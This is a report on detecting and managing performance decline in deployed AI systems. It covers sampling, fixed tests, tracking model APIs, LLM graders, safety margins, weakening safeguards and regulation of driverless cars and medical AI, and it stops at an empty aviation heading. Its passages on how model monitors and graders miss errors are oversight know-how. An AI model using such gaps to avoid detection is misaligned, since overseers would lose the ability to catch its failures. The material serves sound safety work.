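Staff can save effort by checking a larger share of the cases where errors are likely. Suppose a program reports low confidence in 10% of its cases and gets 32% of them wrong, while it gets only 2% of the others wrong. The overall error rate is 5%. To estimate that rate with a margin of error of 1.5 points, the most efficient plan checks 138 low-confidence cases and 371 others, or 509 in total. Simple random sampling would need 811 checks for the same margin.

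The staff must then weight the results by the size of each group: 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%. If they counted errors among the 509 cases without weighting, they would find about 52 and estimate the error rate at 10%, twice the true figure.

Checking only the doubtful cases creates a worse problem. If the program's error rate on confident cases rose from 2% to 6%, its overall error rate would be 8.6%, but staff who assumed the rate on those cases hadn't changed would still report 5%. Every group therefore needs some random checks, including the confident cases.

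Targeting also fails when the signal used to choose cases doesn't detect the problem. Li tested monitors in which a cheap model graded every answer and a better, more expensive one rechecked some of them. Using the cheap model's scores to choose which answers to recheck cost almost as much as rechecking everything, because the cheap model could not detect the errors that mattered. A monitor that rechecked more answers as evidence of a decline grew cost about a quarter as much as using the better model on everything, but took longer to detect the decline. Li also cites a proof that, for one common way of combining cheap predictions with a few checked answers, choosing the most uncertain cases is no better in the long run than checking a fixed share.

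### Repeating a fixed test on a language model

Providers can change an online language model without changing its version name, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes. A company can check for this by asking the model the same questions every day and comparing the scores. Because the questions and correct answers stay the same, a lasting drop in the score suggests that the service has changed.

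Small drops are hard to detect this way. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right, each round needs about 2,900 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77%. Repeating the same questions can reduce that number, but only if the model answers them consistently.

The test may also leave out whatever has got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to its programming tool on 16 April 2026, telling the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. After users complained about the tool, engineers ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. An earlier fault made the tool repeatedly delete the model's previous reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour,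 which ordinary tests rarely include. Neither problem affected customers who used the model directly, so a test of the model alone would have missed both.

After its 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems its customers use. This is a sensible precaution against server faults, but a fixed test becomes less representative of actual use as users bring new kinds of work. If the test questions leak into a later model's training data, that model's score can rise without the service improving.

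Detecting that a model has changed is much cheaper than detecting that it has got worse. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent model services the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes among 189 model services. Two providers replied to their questions but would not give details, though one said it made changes regularly.

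This check costs about $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a test based on 100 algebra questions. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace supply the necessary probabilities. The check also doesn't distinguish degradation from improvement, so a company would use it to decide when to run a more expensive test.

### Grading live answers with a second model

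A second language model can grade the answers that users actually receive, which avoids relying on stale questions. The grader also makes errors, and these distort the measured error rate even if they stay constant. Suppose it accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones. If 95% of the answers are good, it accepts 86.5% of all answers, so the service's error rate appears to be 13.5% instead of 5%.

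People can correct for this by grading some of the answers themselves to measure the grader's errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula:

True share of good answers = (a + r − 1) / (g + r − 1)

Here a is the share of answers the grader accepts, g is the share of good answers it accepts, and r is the share of bad answers it rejects. In the example, the corrected share of good answers is (0.865 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.95. The correction becomes unreliable when the grader is poor. If g and r were both 0.55, the denominator would be 0.1, and an error of one point in a would become ten points in the result. The correction also can't fully remove the risk of correlated errors, since a grader that misses the same kinds of mistakes the model makes may reject few of the bad answers that matter most.

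The grader can change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient, so an unchanged service would have seemed to improve. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that newer graders aren't reliably more accurate. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new grader with about 200 gradings before using it. If it is only more lenient or strict, the company can adjust its scores. If it ranks the answers differently, the company has to regrade the old answers, and if it gives nearly everything the same score, the company should not use it.

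Li's method checks the grader by having it regularly rescore some of a fixed set of answers that people graded once. The service can't affect these old answers, so a change in their scores must come from the grader. In the main set-up, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs after a switch from one Gemini model to another. After a change to stricter grading instructions, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. When the fixed answers and the live ones set off alarms at about the same time, the method always attributes the change to the grader, so it could miss a real decline in the service that coincides with a change in the grader.

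A fixed set also can't show whether the grader still agrees with people about new kinds of requests. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that this agreement can decline even if the grader stays the same, because users start asking for different things. A company therefore needs people to grade a fresh random sample of live answers as well as the fixed set.

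## Raising the alarm before performance becomes unsafe

A company that grades a fresh random sample of answers can find out whether its service has got worse, but it also needs to know how long it can wait before acting. That depends on the tolerance limit, the error rate beyond which users must restrict, repair or withdraw a system. The safety margin is the difference between the current error rate and that limit.

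Engineers who maintain machinery treat detection and prediction as separate tasks. *Prognostics*, a guide from the engineering association IEEE, distinguishes diagnostics, which identifies a fault that has already occurred, from prognostics, which estimates when a component's performance will fall below an acceptable level. A CUSUM alarm is diagnostic. It indicates that a program's error rate has probably risen, but doesn't predict when the rate will become unacceptable.

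### How much time is left

A simple rule connects the two tasks:

Time left = safety margin ÷ rate of decline − detection delay − time to repair

Suppose a hospital uses a program with an error rate of 5% and sets the limit at 8%, the error rate of its human readers. If the program's error rate rises by 0.25 percentage points a month, it reaches the limit after 12 months. If staff need 7 months to detect the decline and 6 to repair the program, the repair comes a month late, when the error rate is 8.25%. To finish the repair in time, the hospital needs a margin of at least 13 × 0.25 = 3.25 points between the starting error rate and the limit, so the program has to start at 4.75% or lower.

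A seven-month delay is realistic, since the CUSUM in the earlier example needed eight or nine months at a strict setting to detect this same decline. Maintenance engineers use the term P-F interval for the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the failure itself. Apelgren, in *Use P-F Intervals to Map, Avert Failures*, considers the concept widely misunderstood. Here the interval is five months, but the repair takes six.

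The hospital can manage with a smaller margin if it can stop relying on the program before the repair is ready:

| Plan | Months to detect | Months to act | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 7 | 6 | 3.25 points |
| Repair it, with outcomes arriving three months late | 10 | 6 | 4 points |
| Repair it, after detecting the decline twice as fast | 3.5 | 6 | 2.4 points |
| Return to human readers during the repair | 7 | 1 | 2 points |

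In this example, having human readers ready to take over helps more than halving the detection delay.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the rate of decline. If staff fit a straight line to seven monthly error rates, each based on 1,000 cases, chance alone gives the slope a 95% range of about 0.27 points a month either side of the estimate. By the seventh month, the program's error rate is 1.25 points below the limit. If it rises by the estimated 0.25 points a month, it will reach the limit in five months. At 0.52 points, the top of the range, it will take about ten weeks, and at the bottom of the range the error rate isn't rising at all. NASA, the US space agency, warns that an estimate of remaining life with very wide uncertainty may be useless for deciding what to do. A cautious hospital would plan for ten weeks while it checked more cases.

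Real declines may not follow a straight line either. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked a model that forecasts how heavily computers will be used. Its error stayed fairly constant in most of the 16 data series but jumped in a few. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicted which customers would leave a mobile operator and met its targets for up to five months. By then, the share of its warnings that were correct had fallen sharply, and measures of drift in its inputs did not explain why. If a program's error rate jumps from 5% to 9% overnight, the hospital has no margin left and can only limit the harm by reacting quickly.

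### When safeguards weaken together

A program's error harms a patient only if everyone who could catch it misses it. Suppose three people check each reading, and each misses 10% of the program's errors. If their misses are independent, 1 in 1,000 errors gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each begins to miss 20%, that rises to 8 in 1,000.

The program may be getting worse while the checks on it weaken. In 100,000 X-rays, an error rate of 5% produces 5,000 errors, and the original checks miss five of them. At 8%, the program makes 8,000 errors, and the weaker checks miss 64. The program's error rate has risen by 60%, but almost 13 times as many errors reach patients.

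Checkers usually don't miss errors independently, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose that each of three checkers misses 55% of the hard errors and 5% of the others. If 10% of the errors are hard, each checker misses 10% overall, and the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 17 in 1,000. If drift raises the share of hard errors to 30%, each checker misses 20% overall, and 50 in 1,000 get past all three.

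| Errors that pass all three checks, per 1,000 | Each check misses 10% | Each check misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 | 8 |
| Some errors are hard for every checker | 17 | 50 |
| All three miss the same errors | 100 | 200 |

The proportional rise is smaller when the checks are dependent, but only because they were much weaker to begin with. A hospital that multiplied the three miss rates together would have overestimated its safety by a factor of 17.

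Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) explains why several safeguards may weaken without anyone noticing. When a system has several safeguards, neglecting one has no immediate visible effect, so pressure to save money tends to weaken them all. His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for its design, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew had each made decisions that seemed sensible locally, but none of them could see what state the other safeguards were in. A hospital could test whether its own checks have weakened by occasionally giving its checkers X-rays with known errors and counting how many each checker caught and how many all of them missed.

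### Early signs of trouble

Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so they can reveal a trend sooner. In the independent example, a near miss is an error that only the last checker catches. There would be 45 near misses among the original 5,000 errors and 256 among the later 8,000, compared with 5 and 64 errors that reach patients. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) argues that without detailed analysis of such events, organisations cannot know where the limit of safe performance is until they cross it. But staff have to report near misses, and Reason thinks they will do so only if they trust managers not to punish blameless mistakes. A fall in reports can also mean that the last checker is missing more errors.

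Counts of human overrides have a similar weakness. Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and staff correct 60% of them, which makes 30 overrides. Later it gets 80 of 1,000 wrong, but staff have come to trust it and correct only 35%, which makes 28. Overrides have fallen slightly, while uncorrected errors have risen from 20 to 52. Override counts become useful when a hospital compares them with random checks.

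*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) recommends tracking how much an AI agent's scores vary within each type of task, because an average can hide serious failures. An agent that scores 80 on each of five tasks has the same average as one that scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth.

But a failing model can also become more uniform. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three older language models conversations of 100 turns in which they had to track things such as a budget or warehouse stock. When the models had the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. The logical coherence of their replies fell far less. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on this measure, repeated replies to the same question became more alike. A model that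 has the stock wrong can go on reasoning consistently from the wrong figure. None of the signals reliably gave an early warning across the models once Şenol limited false alarms, though a single conversation may be too short to reveal anything but a very large drop. Such short conversations are also only indirect evidence about declines over months.

Complaints usually arrive after the harm. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a content recommendation system that gradually favoured what people clicked on over what they found useful. A drop in the number of users who stayed helped reveal this, but it also came late. Late signs are still useful. Anthropic's customers were complaining about its 2025 faults weeks before the company began the investigation that found them.

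Some operators monitor the surrounding software for early signs of decline. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) monitored working AI agents for 15 days and proposed two measures as leading indicators because they respond strongly to failures in shared infrastructure. Its analysis of recovery covers only two declines, one that ended by itself after an hour and a half and one that needed human help. Two cases are too few to show that the measures would predict another decline.

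### Critical slowing down

Some systems have a tipping point, a threshold at which a small further change abruptly shifts them into a different state. An overfished population, for example, can hold steady for years and then collapse. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) explain why such systems often recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach the threshold, which is called critical slowing down. The forces that return the system to normal gradually weaken and disappear at the threshold.

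Their simplest model describes how far the system is from its normal state, y, at regular intervals:

yₙ₊₁ = a × yₙ + s × εₙ

Here a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one interval, ε is a new random disturbance and s sets its typical size. When a is close to 1, old disturbances have hardly faded before new ones arrive, so they pile up. The variance of y is:

Variance = s² / (1 − a²)

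| Share remaining, a | Intervals until half the disturbance has gone | Variance, if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

In this model, a is also the correlation between one measurement and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation. An observer can therefore look for rising autocorrelation and variance without deliberately disturbing the system.

Slowing recovery can warn of an approaching threshold only if the system nears it slowly relative to its recovery speed, disturbances are mild, and someone measures the right quantity often enough. A sudden shock gives no such warning. Even under gradual change, the slowing may become detectable only long after the system has passed the point of no return, according to *Predicting tipping points* (2026). *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that disturbances that become more correlated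 over time can produce a similar signal in a system that is not approaching a threshold.

A warning signal may be detectable but of little practical use, as research on honeybee colonies shows. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, found that mathematical models of a colony show critical slowing down before collapse. They also detected the expected trends in temperature records from real hives, but these trends did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better predictor, though still a modest one.

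The results are more encouraging for drones. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew a small drone 247 times with its propeller blades intact or with 10% or 15% damage. The drone consistently lost control at around 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions. Autocorrelation in the rotor speeds was higher with damage than without it in 59% of comparisons at 10% damage and 76% at 15%, where chance would give 50%. At 10%, the signal appeared while the drone still flew almost normally, but it was weak. It also didn't show how far the drone was from the threshold, so it could not supply the safety margin for the time-left rule.

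No study appears to have shown critical slowing down in a deployed AI model. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) predicts it for groups of AI agents that adjust to one another, but only in a mathematical model. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data collapse without this warning.

A locked program that reads X-rays is also unlikely to show slower recovery, because it has no state to recover. An error on one image has no effect on the next, so any correlation between errors must come from the images. Recovery can slow, however, in the department that uses the program. Suppose its radiologists can review 100 flagged X-rays a day. If 80 arrive each day, they clear a backlog of 100 in five days. If the program starts to flag 95 a day, the same backlog takes 20 days, and at 99 it takes 100. Managers could then take slower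 recovery from a busy week as a warning that the staff were close to being overwhelmed, but it would not show whether the program's readings were still accurate.

### How organisations get used to warnings

An alarm doesn't help if people have become used to ignoring it. Rasmussen describes how work drifts towards the boundary of safety as managers look for savings and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this drift in a computer simulation. The simulation supports the logic of his account, but it can't show how common such drift is, because the pressures he described are built into it.

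*System Effects*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines two space shuttle accidents. Hot gas had repeatedly eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets before Challenger was lost in 1986, and foam had repeatedly broken off and struck the shuttle before Columbia was lost in 2003. NASA's engineers knew about both problems for years. Some flights had less damage than the one before, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the fault. Other incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it seemed normal. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

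Monthly error rates can lead to the same mistake. If a program's true error rate is 8%, the rate measured in 1,000 cases typically varies by about 0.9 percentage points. Staff might see 8.6% one month and 7.5% the next, and conclude that the problem has gone away. After a few such months, 8.6% no longer looks alarming. The software developer Simon Willison relays a similar worry that companies are getting used to trusting unreliable output from language models because nothing has gone badly wrong yet.

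A larger safety margin doesn't fully solve this, because when a program's error rate is far below the limit, managers have an obvious reason to save money by dropping a second reader. Rasmussen thinks working close to a visible boundary may be safer than demanding a very large margin that people will gradually use up. The calculation above still sets a minimum, but the hospital should also publish the current error rate beside the limit and treat the removal of a check as a change to the whole system.

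The people responsible for safety also need to be independent of the activity they oversee. Vaughan reports that NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for their budget and could not run their own tests. After the Challenger disaster, investigators recommended an office with direct authority over safety, but local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. By the same reasoning, the budget of the person who can switch off a hospital's AI should not depend on the savings from it.

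### Matching the response to the evidence

Companies commonly set limits on how long a service may be unavailable. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that this is insufficient for AI, which tends to get worse while it is still running. Firms should also set a limit for correctness and decide beforehand "how bad is too bad". For the program in the example, a hospital could agree on four responses in advance:

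| Response | When to use it | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A first alarm or a run of near misses | Check a fresh random sample and look for a new scanner, software version or type of patient |
| Restrict | The sample confirms a rise | Have a person read every image as well, or stop using the program for the affected group |
| Fall back | The error rate may plausibly have reached 8% | Return to human readers, or to an older version if an update caused the fault |
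| Withdraw | The repair fails or nobody can find the cause | Stop using the program until it passes a new test |

If a fault is sudden and severe, the hospital is justified in going straight to the fallback. It also has to keep the fallback working by having enough readers with enough recent practice to take over.

The early steps should take little effort because most first alarms may be false. Suppose a decline is under way in 2% of months, and a monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those months and 5% of the others. Over 1,000 months, it would raise 16 real alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter would be real. If staff then ran an equally accurate test on new cases, about 13 real alarms and two or three false ones would remain, so 84% would be real. But if the second test takes a month, the hospital needs another 0.25 points of margin.

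False alarms waste time and do lasting damage, because staff who have investigated ten of them may not look closely at the next alarm. Reason lists untrustworthy alarms among what he calls latent conditions, weaknesses that can lie unnoticed in an organisation for years until something else goes wrong.

Switching to human readers needlessly can also harm patients directly. If human readers get 8% of cases wrong and the program still gets only 5% wrong, a month of human reading adds about 30 errors per 1,000 X-rays. In the first example, repairing the program a month late led to only about one more error than a program exactly at the limit would have made. Over the full 13 months, though, the decline caused about 210 more errors than a steady 5% error rate would have, nearly all of them before the program reached the limit. The hospital has good reason to start the repair early and add a second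 reader while it waits, but little reason to replace the program with less accurate human readers at the first alarm.

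## What regulators and courts require in medicine, road transport and aviation

The hospital in the last example chose its own tolerance limit and planned its responses. Hospitals, carmakers and airlines also have to follow rules about how good a machine must be before it is used, who is responsible for its errors and who must monitor it for decline. These rules vary widely by sector, and governments are still writing many of them.

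### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares self-driving cars with human drivers. The Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a self-driving car only if it can drive itself safely and legally. A separate statement of safety principles will define "safely". According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the principles must aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads that are safer with the cars than without them.

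The trade association techUK supports the standard in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, calling it "a materially higher bar than the average driver". But there is too little mileage data on drivers who meet that standard to say what crash rate a car would need to match.

The government's draft avoids this problem by describing behaviour instead of setting numerical targets. Its ten principles include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding safely to the emergency services. A company can test such behaviour on a track in weeks, while comparing deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. But a car could pass every test and still crash more often than a careful human driver, perhaps in situations nobody thought to test.

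The draft also addresses the objection that driverless cars might shift danger onto pedestrians. The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* quotes a requirement to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Like Koopman's proposal, this requirement would allow a small increase for one group if everyone else became much safer. Any comparison with human drivers would have to use data from similar places and circumstances, which might prevent disputes like the one over Waymo's human benchmark in San Francisco.

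The consultation ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026, but none of this is final until Parliament approves the finished statement. In October, techUK expected a further consultation around the turn of the year on the rest of the regulatory framework.

Under the Act, each authorised car will have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. A person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for most driving offences committed while the car drives itself. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Insurers will need the car's data to find out whether the person or the software was driving. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to that data among the issues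 still to be settled.

The government also has to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year. A decline might become dangerous within months, so an annual assessment can't be the main defence, and the companies' own monitoring matters more. Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the draft principles don't expressly cover data collection or monitoring. This omission is less serious because the Act gives the government separate powers to monitor safety data and enforce the rules.

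### The UN rules and the American exception

In June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries approved identical rules in two votes because two international agreements cover vehicle standards. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 members, once one member country approves a car, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

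The 1958 version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, which means at least 13, object within six months. A UN official told AFP that he expected the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, explains that a manufacturer must present a safety case rather than meet a maximum crash rate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, monitor its cars in use and report safety-related events to the authorities.

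Here too the benchmark is a competent and careful driver. Under a proposed guidance note, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply that level of safety. Two manufacturers could therefore argue for different versions of the same standard, and the approval authority would have to decide whether each was strict enough. Britain has also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary.

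The United States voted for the UN rules but doesn't have to adopt them. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and in March 2026 no federal regulation dealt specifically with automated driving. Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into US law. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. For now, states such as California use permits to decide which driverless cars may drive on their roads.

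Federal rules are stricter about reporting crashes than about preventing them. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far the vehicles drove. IIHS, the insurers' research institute, has criticized this gap. According to ConsumerAffairs, a person would probably have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes in the institute's study to the police, or about 160. The institute could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo.

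Suppose another company had 20 such crashes. Its crash rate would be about a quarter of the human rate in the IIHS study if its cars had driven 20 million miles, but about the same as the human rate if they had driven five million. A regulator also can't tell from the number of crashes whether a company's cars are getting worse, because the number would double if the cars drove twice as far at the same crash rate.

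### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways, or motorways, without a driver in November 2025. Within six months, its cars were driving into roadworks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo's cars drive past closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix, in six separate events |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
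| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the software on 3,871 cars |
| 25 June | Waymo's cars begin to return to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic in San Francisco |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
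| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

The details up to June come from Waymo's own recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The update was meant to correct both faults and slow the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

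In the United States, a recall is a formal declaration that a product has a safety defect its maker must fix. For a driverless car, the fix can be a software update, so no one has to take the car to a garage.

The June remedy did not solve the problem. After the November incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the DMV's complaint that these incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective measures. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that trained staff continued to test the cars on freeways from behind the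 wheel.

Both November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo describes a collision that happened after a car followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

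### One bad driver and one faulty program

A Californian who drives into a closed lane can expect a fine and a point on their licence, and four points in a year can lead to a six-month suspension. Other drivers keep their licences, because one person's carelessness is very weak evidence of anybody else's. Since July 2026, state law has allowed police to send a driverless car's manufacturer a notice when the car breaks a traffic rule, but each notice covers only one car on one occasion.

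The June recall covered 3,871 cars after 13 known events in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The cars ran similar software, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, so the recall was not as harsh as it would be if each car were a separate driver. Their errors were correlated, and seven cars made the same mistake on one day. A car that hadn't yet driven into roadworks might not have encountered any.

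California's ban was also narrower than the loss of a licence, because Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets, where the DMV had not found the same hazard. Potter (2026) points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order applied only in California. Waymo itself extended the pause to other states.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-freeway incidents, so neither its good crash record nor a statistical alarm that counted injury crashes would have revealed the fault. The DMV acted on near misses, which is sensible when the next incident could kill a road worker. An average across all road users would also hide the danger to road workers.

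The fault was probably there from the start and came to light as the cars drove more freeway miles. Nothing in Waymo's filing suggests that their handling of roadworks had degraded. A company that only watched for a rising error rate could miss such a fault, because the rate would have been too high from the beginning.

If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, taking them off freeways means some passengers will now travel less safely. Nobody outside the company can work out how large this effect is, because both of the main crash comparisons leave freeways out.

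It is harder to establish that a remedy works. In June, Waymo itself decided when its cars were ready to return, and 133 days later three of them drove into another closure. This time, the DMV will lift the ban only after Waymo shows that its corrections work. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company may test freeway driving outside California with people behind the wheel, which would let it gather evidence without exposing road workers to an unsupervised car.

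In an earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars which had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had failed, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it. A company can update the software in thousands of cars within two weeks, but completing the installation doesn't show that the update solved the problem.

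### Medical devices and planned changes

Medical regulators don't usually ask whether a program is better than a doctor. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is at least as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Manufacturers often compare their programs with human readers as evidence, but the legal benchmark is the older device. The process has no requirement that AI make far fewer errors than people, which is what the Copenhagen staff demanded.

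The FDA normally has to review a significant change to a device before the manufacturer can release it. This is awkward for AI developers, who may want to retrain their models every few months. Since December 2022, American law has let manufacturers get a set of future changes approved in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes in the plan, explain how they will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

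Suppose the maker of a knee program plans to retrain it for new scanners. The plan might allow a new version only if its overall error rate on a fixed set of X-rays stays below 13% and its error rate for each type of scanner rises by no more than two percentage points. The maker could then release a version that meets both conditions to hospitals without another application, but not one that improves the average while exceeding the two-point limit on an old scanner. The second condition would catch the kind of update described earlier, which helped most patients and harmed a few.

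A plan like this controls the changes a manufacturer makes on purpose, but it doesn't protect a hospital against drift in a program that stays the same. American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but neither has a general duty to measure a program's error rate in use. A slow rise in missed fractures may never be reported, because each miss looks like an ordinary mistake. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and how to detect drift, which suggests it had not settled on a method.

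The European Union's written requirements go further. Article 72 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, following a written plan. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to monitor them and tell the provider about risks. Medical AI counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under the EU's medical device rules.

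The AI Act's rules for AI in medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, to August 2028. Either way, Article 72 does not yet bind companies that make X-ray-reading software. The medical device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but the AI Act is more explicit about tracking performance.

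A patient harmed by a medical error can sue a doctor or hospital for negligence and a manufacturer for a defective product. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, confirms that software counts as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by its update or by its failure to supply a needed safety update. Patients don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

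### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Real verdicts about medical AI are rare, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and whose patient was harmed. In some versions of the story, an AI had also missed the problem, and in others, the AI had found it.

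| Missed condition | Held the radiologist liable when the AI also missed it | Held the radiologist liable when the AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but participants judged it more harshly when the AI had been right. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. They could then see that a careful radiologist might have good reason to overrule the AI.

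In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient then came to harm. Accepting the advice reduced the doctor's risk of being found liable when the AI recommended standard care, but rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care instead offered no similar protection.

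If real juries behave this way, doctors have a legal incentive to accept an AI's warnings even when they think the warnings are wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and five of them show disease. If the radiologist overrules every warning, five patients go undiagnosed, and any of them might sue. Accepting every warning sends 95 healthy people for further tests, but few of them are likely to sue. Fear of liability can therefore strengthen automation bias and weaken the human check that hospitals rely on to catch the AI's errors.

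These experiments are only a rough guide to real trials. Participants read a short summary and answered alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses, follow a judge's instructions and argue with one another. Still, the radiology experiment suggests that a hospital should keep good records of its AI's false alarms, since a lawyer defending a radiologist would want to show those records to the jury.

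### Aviation's stricter entry standard

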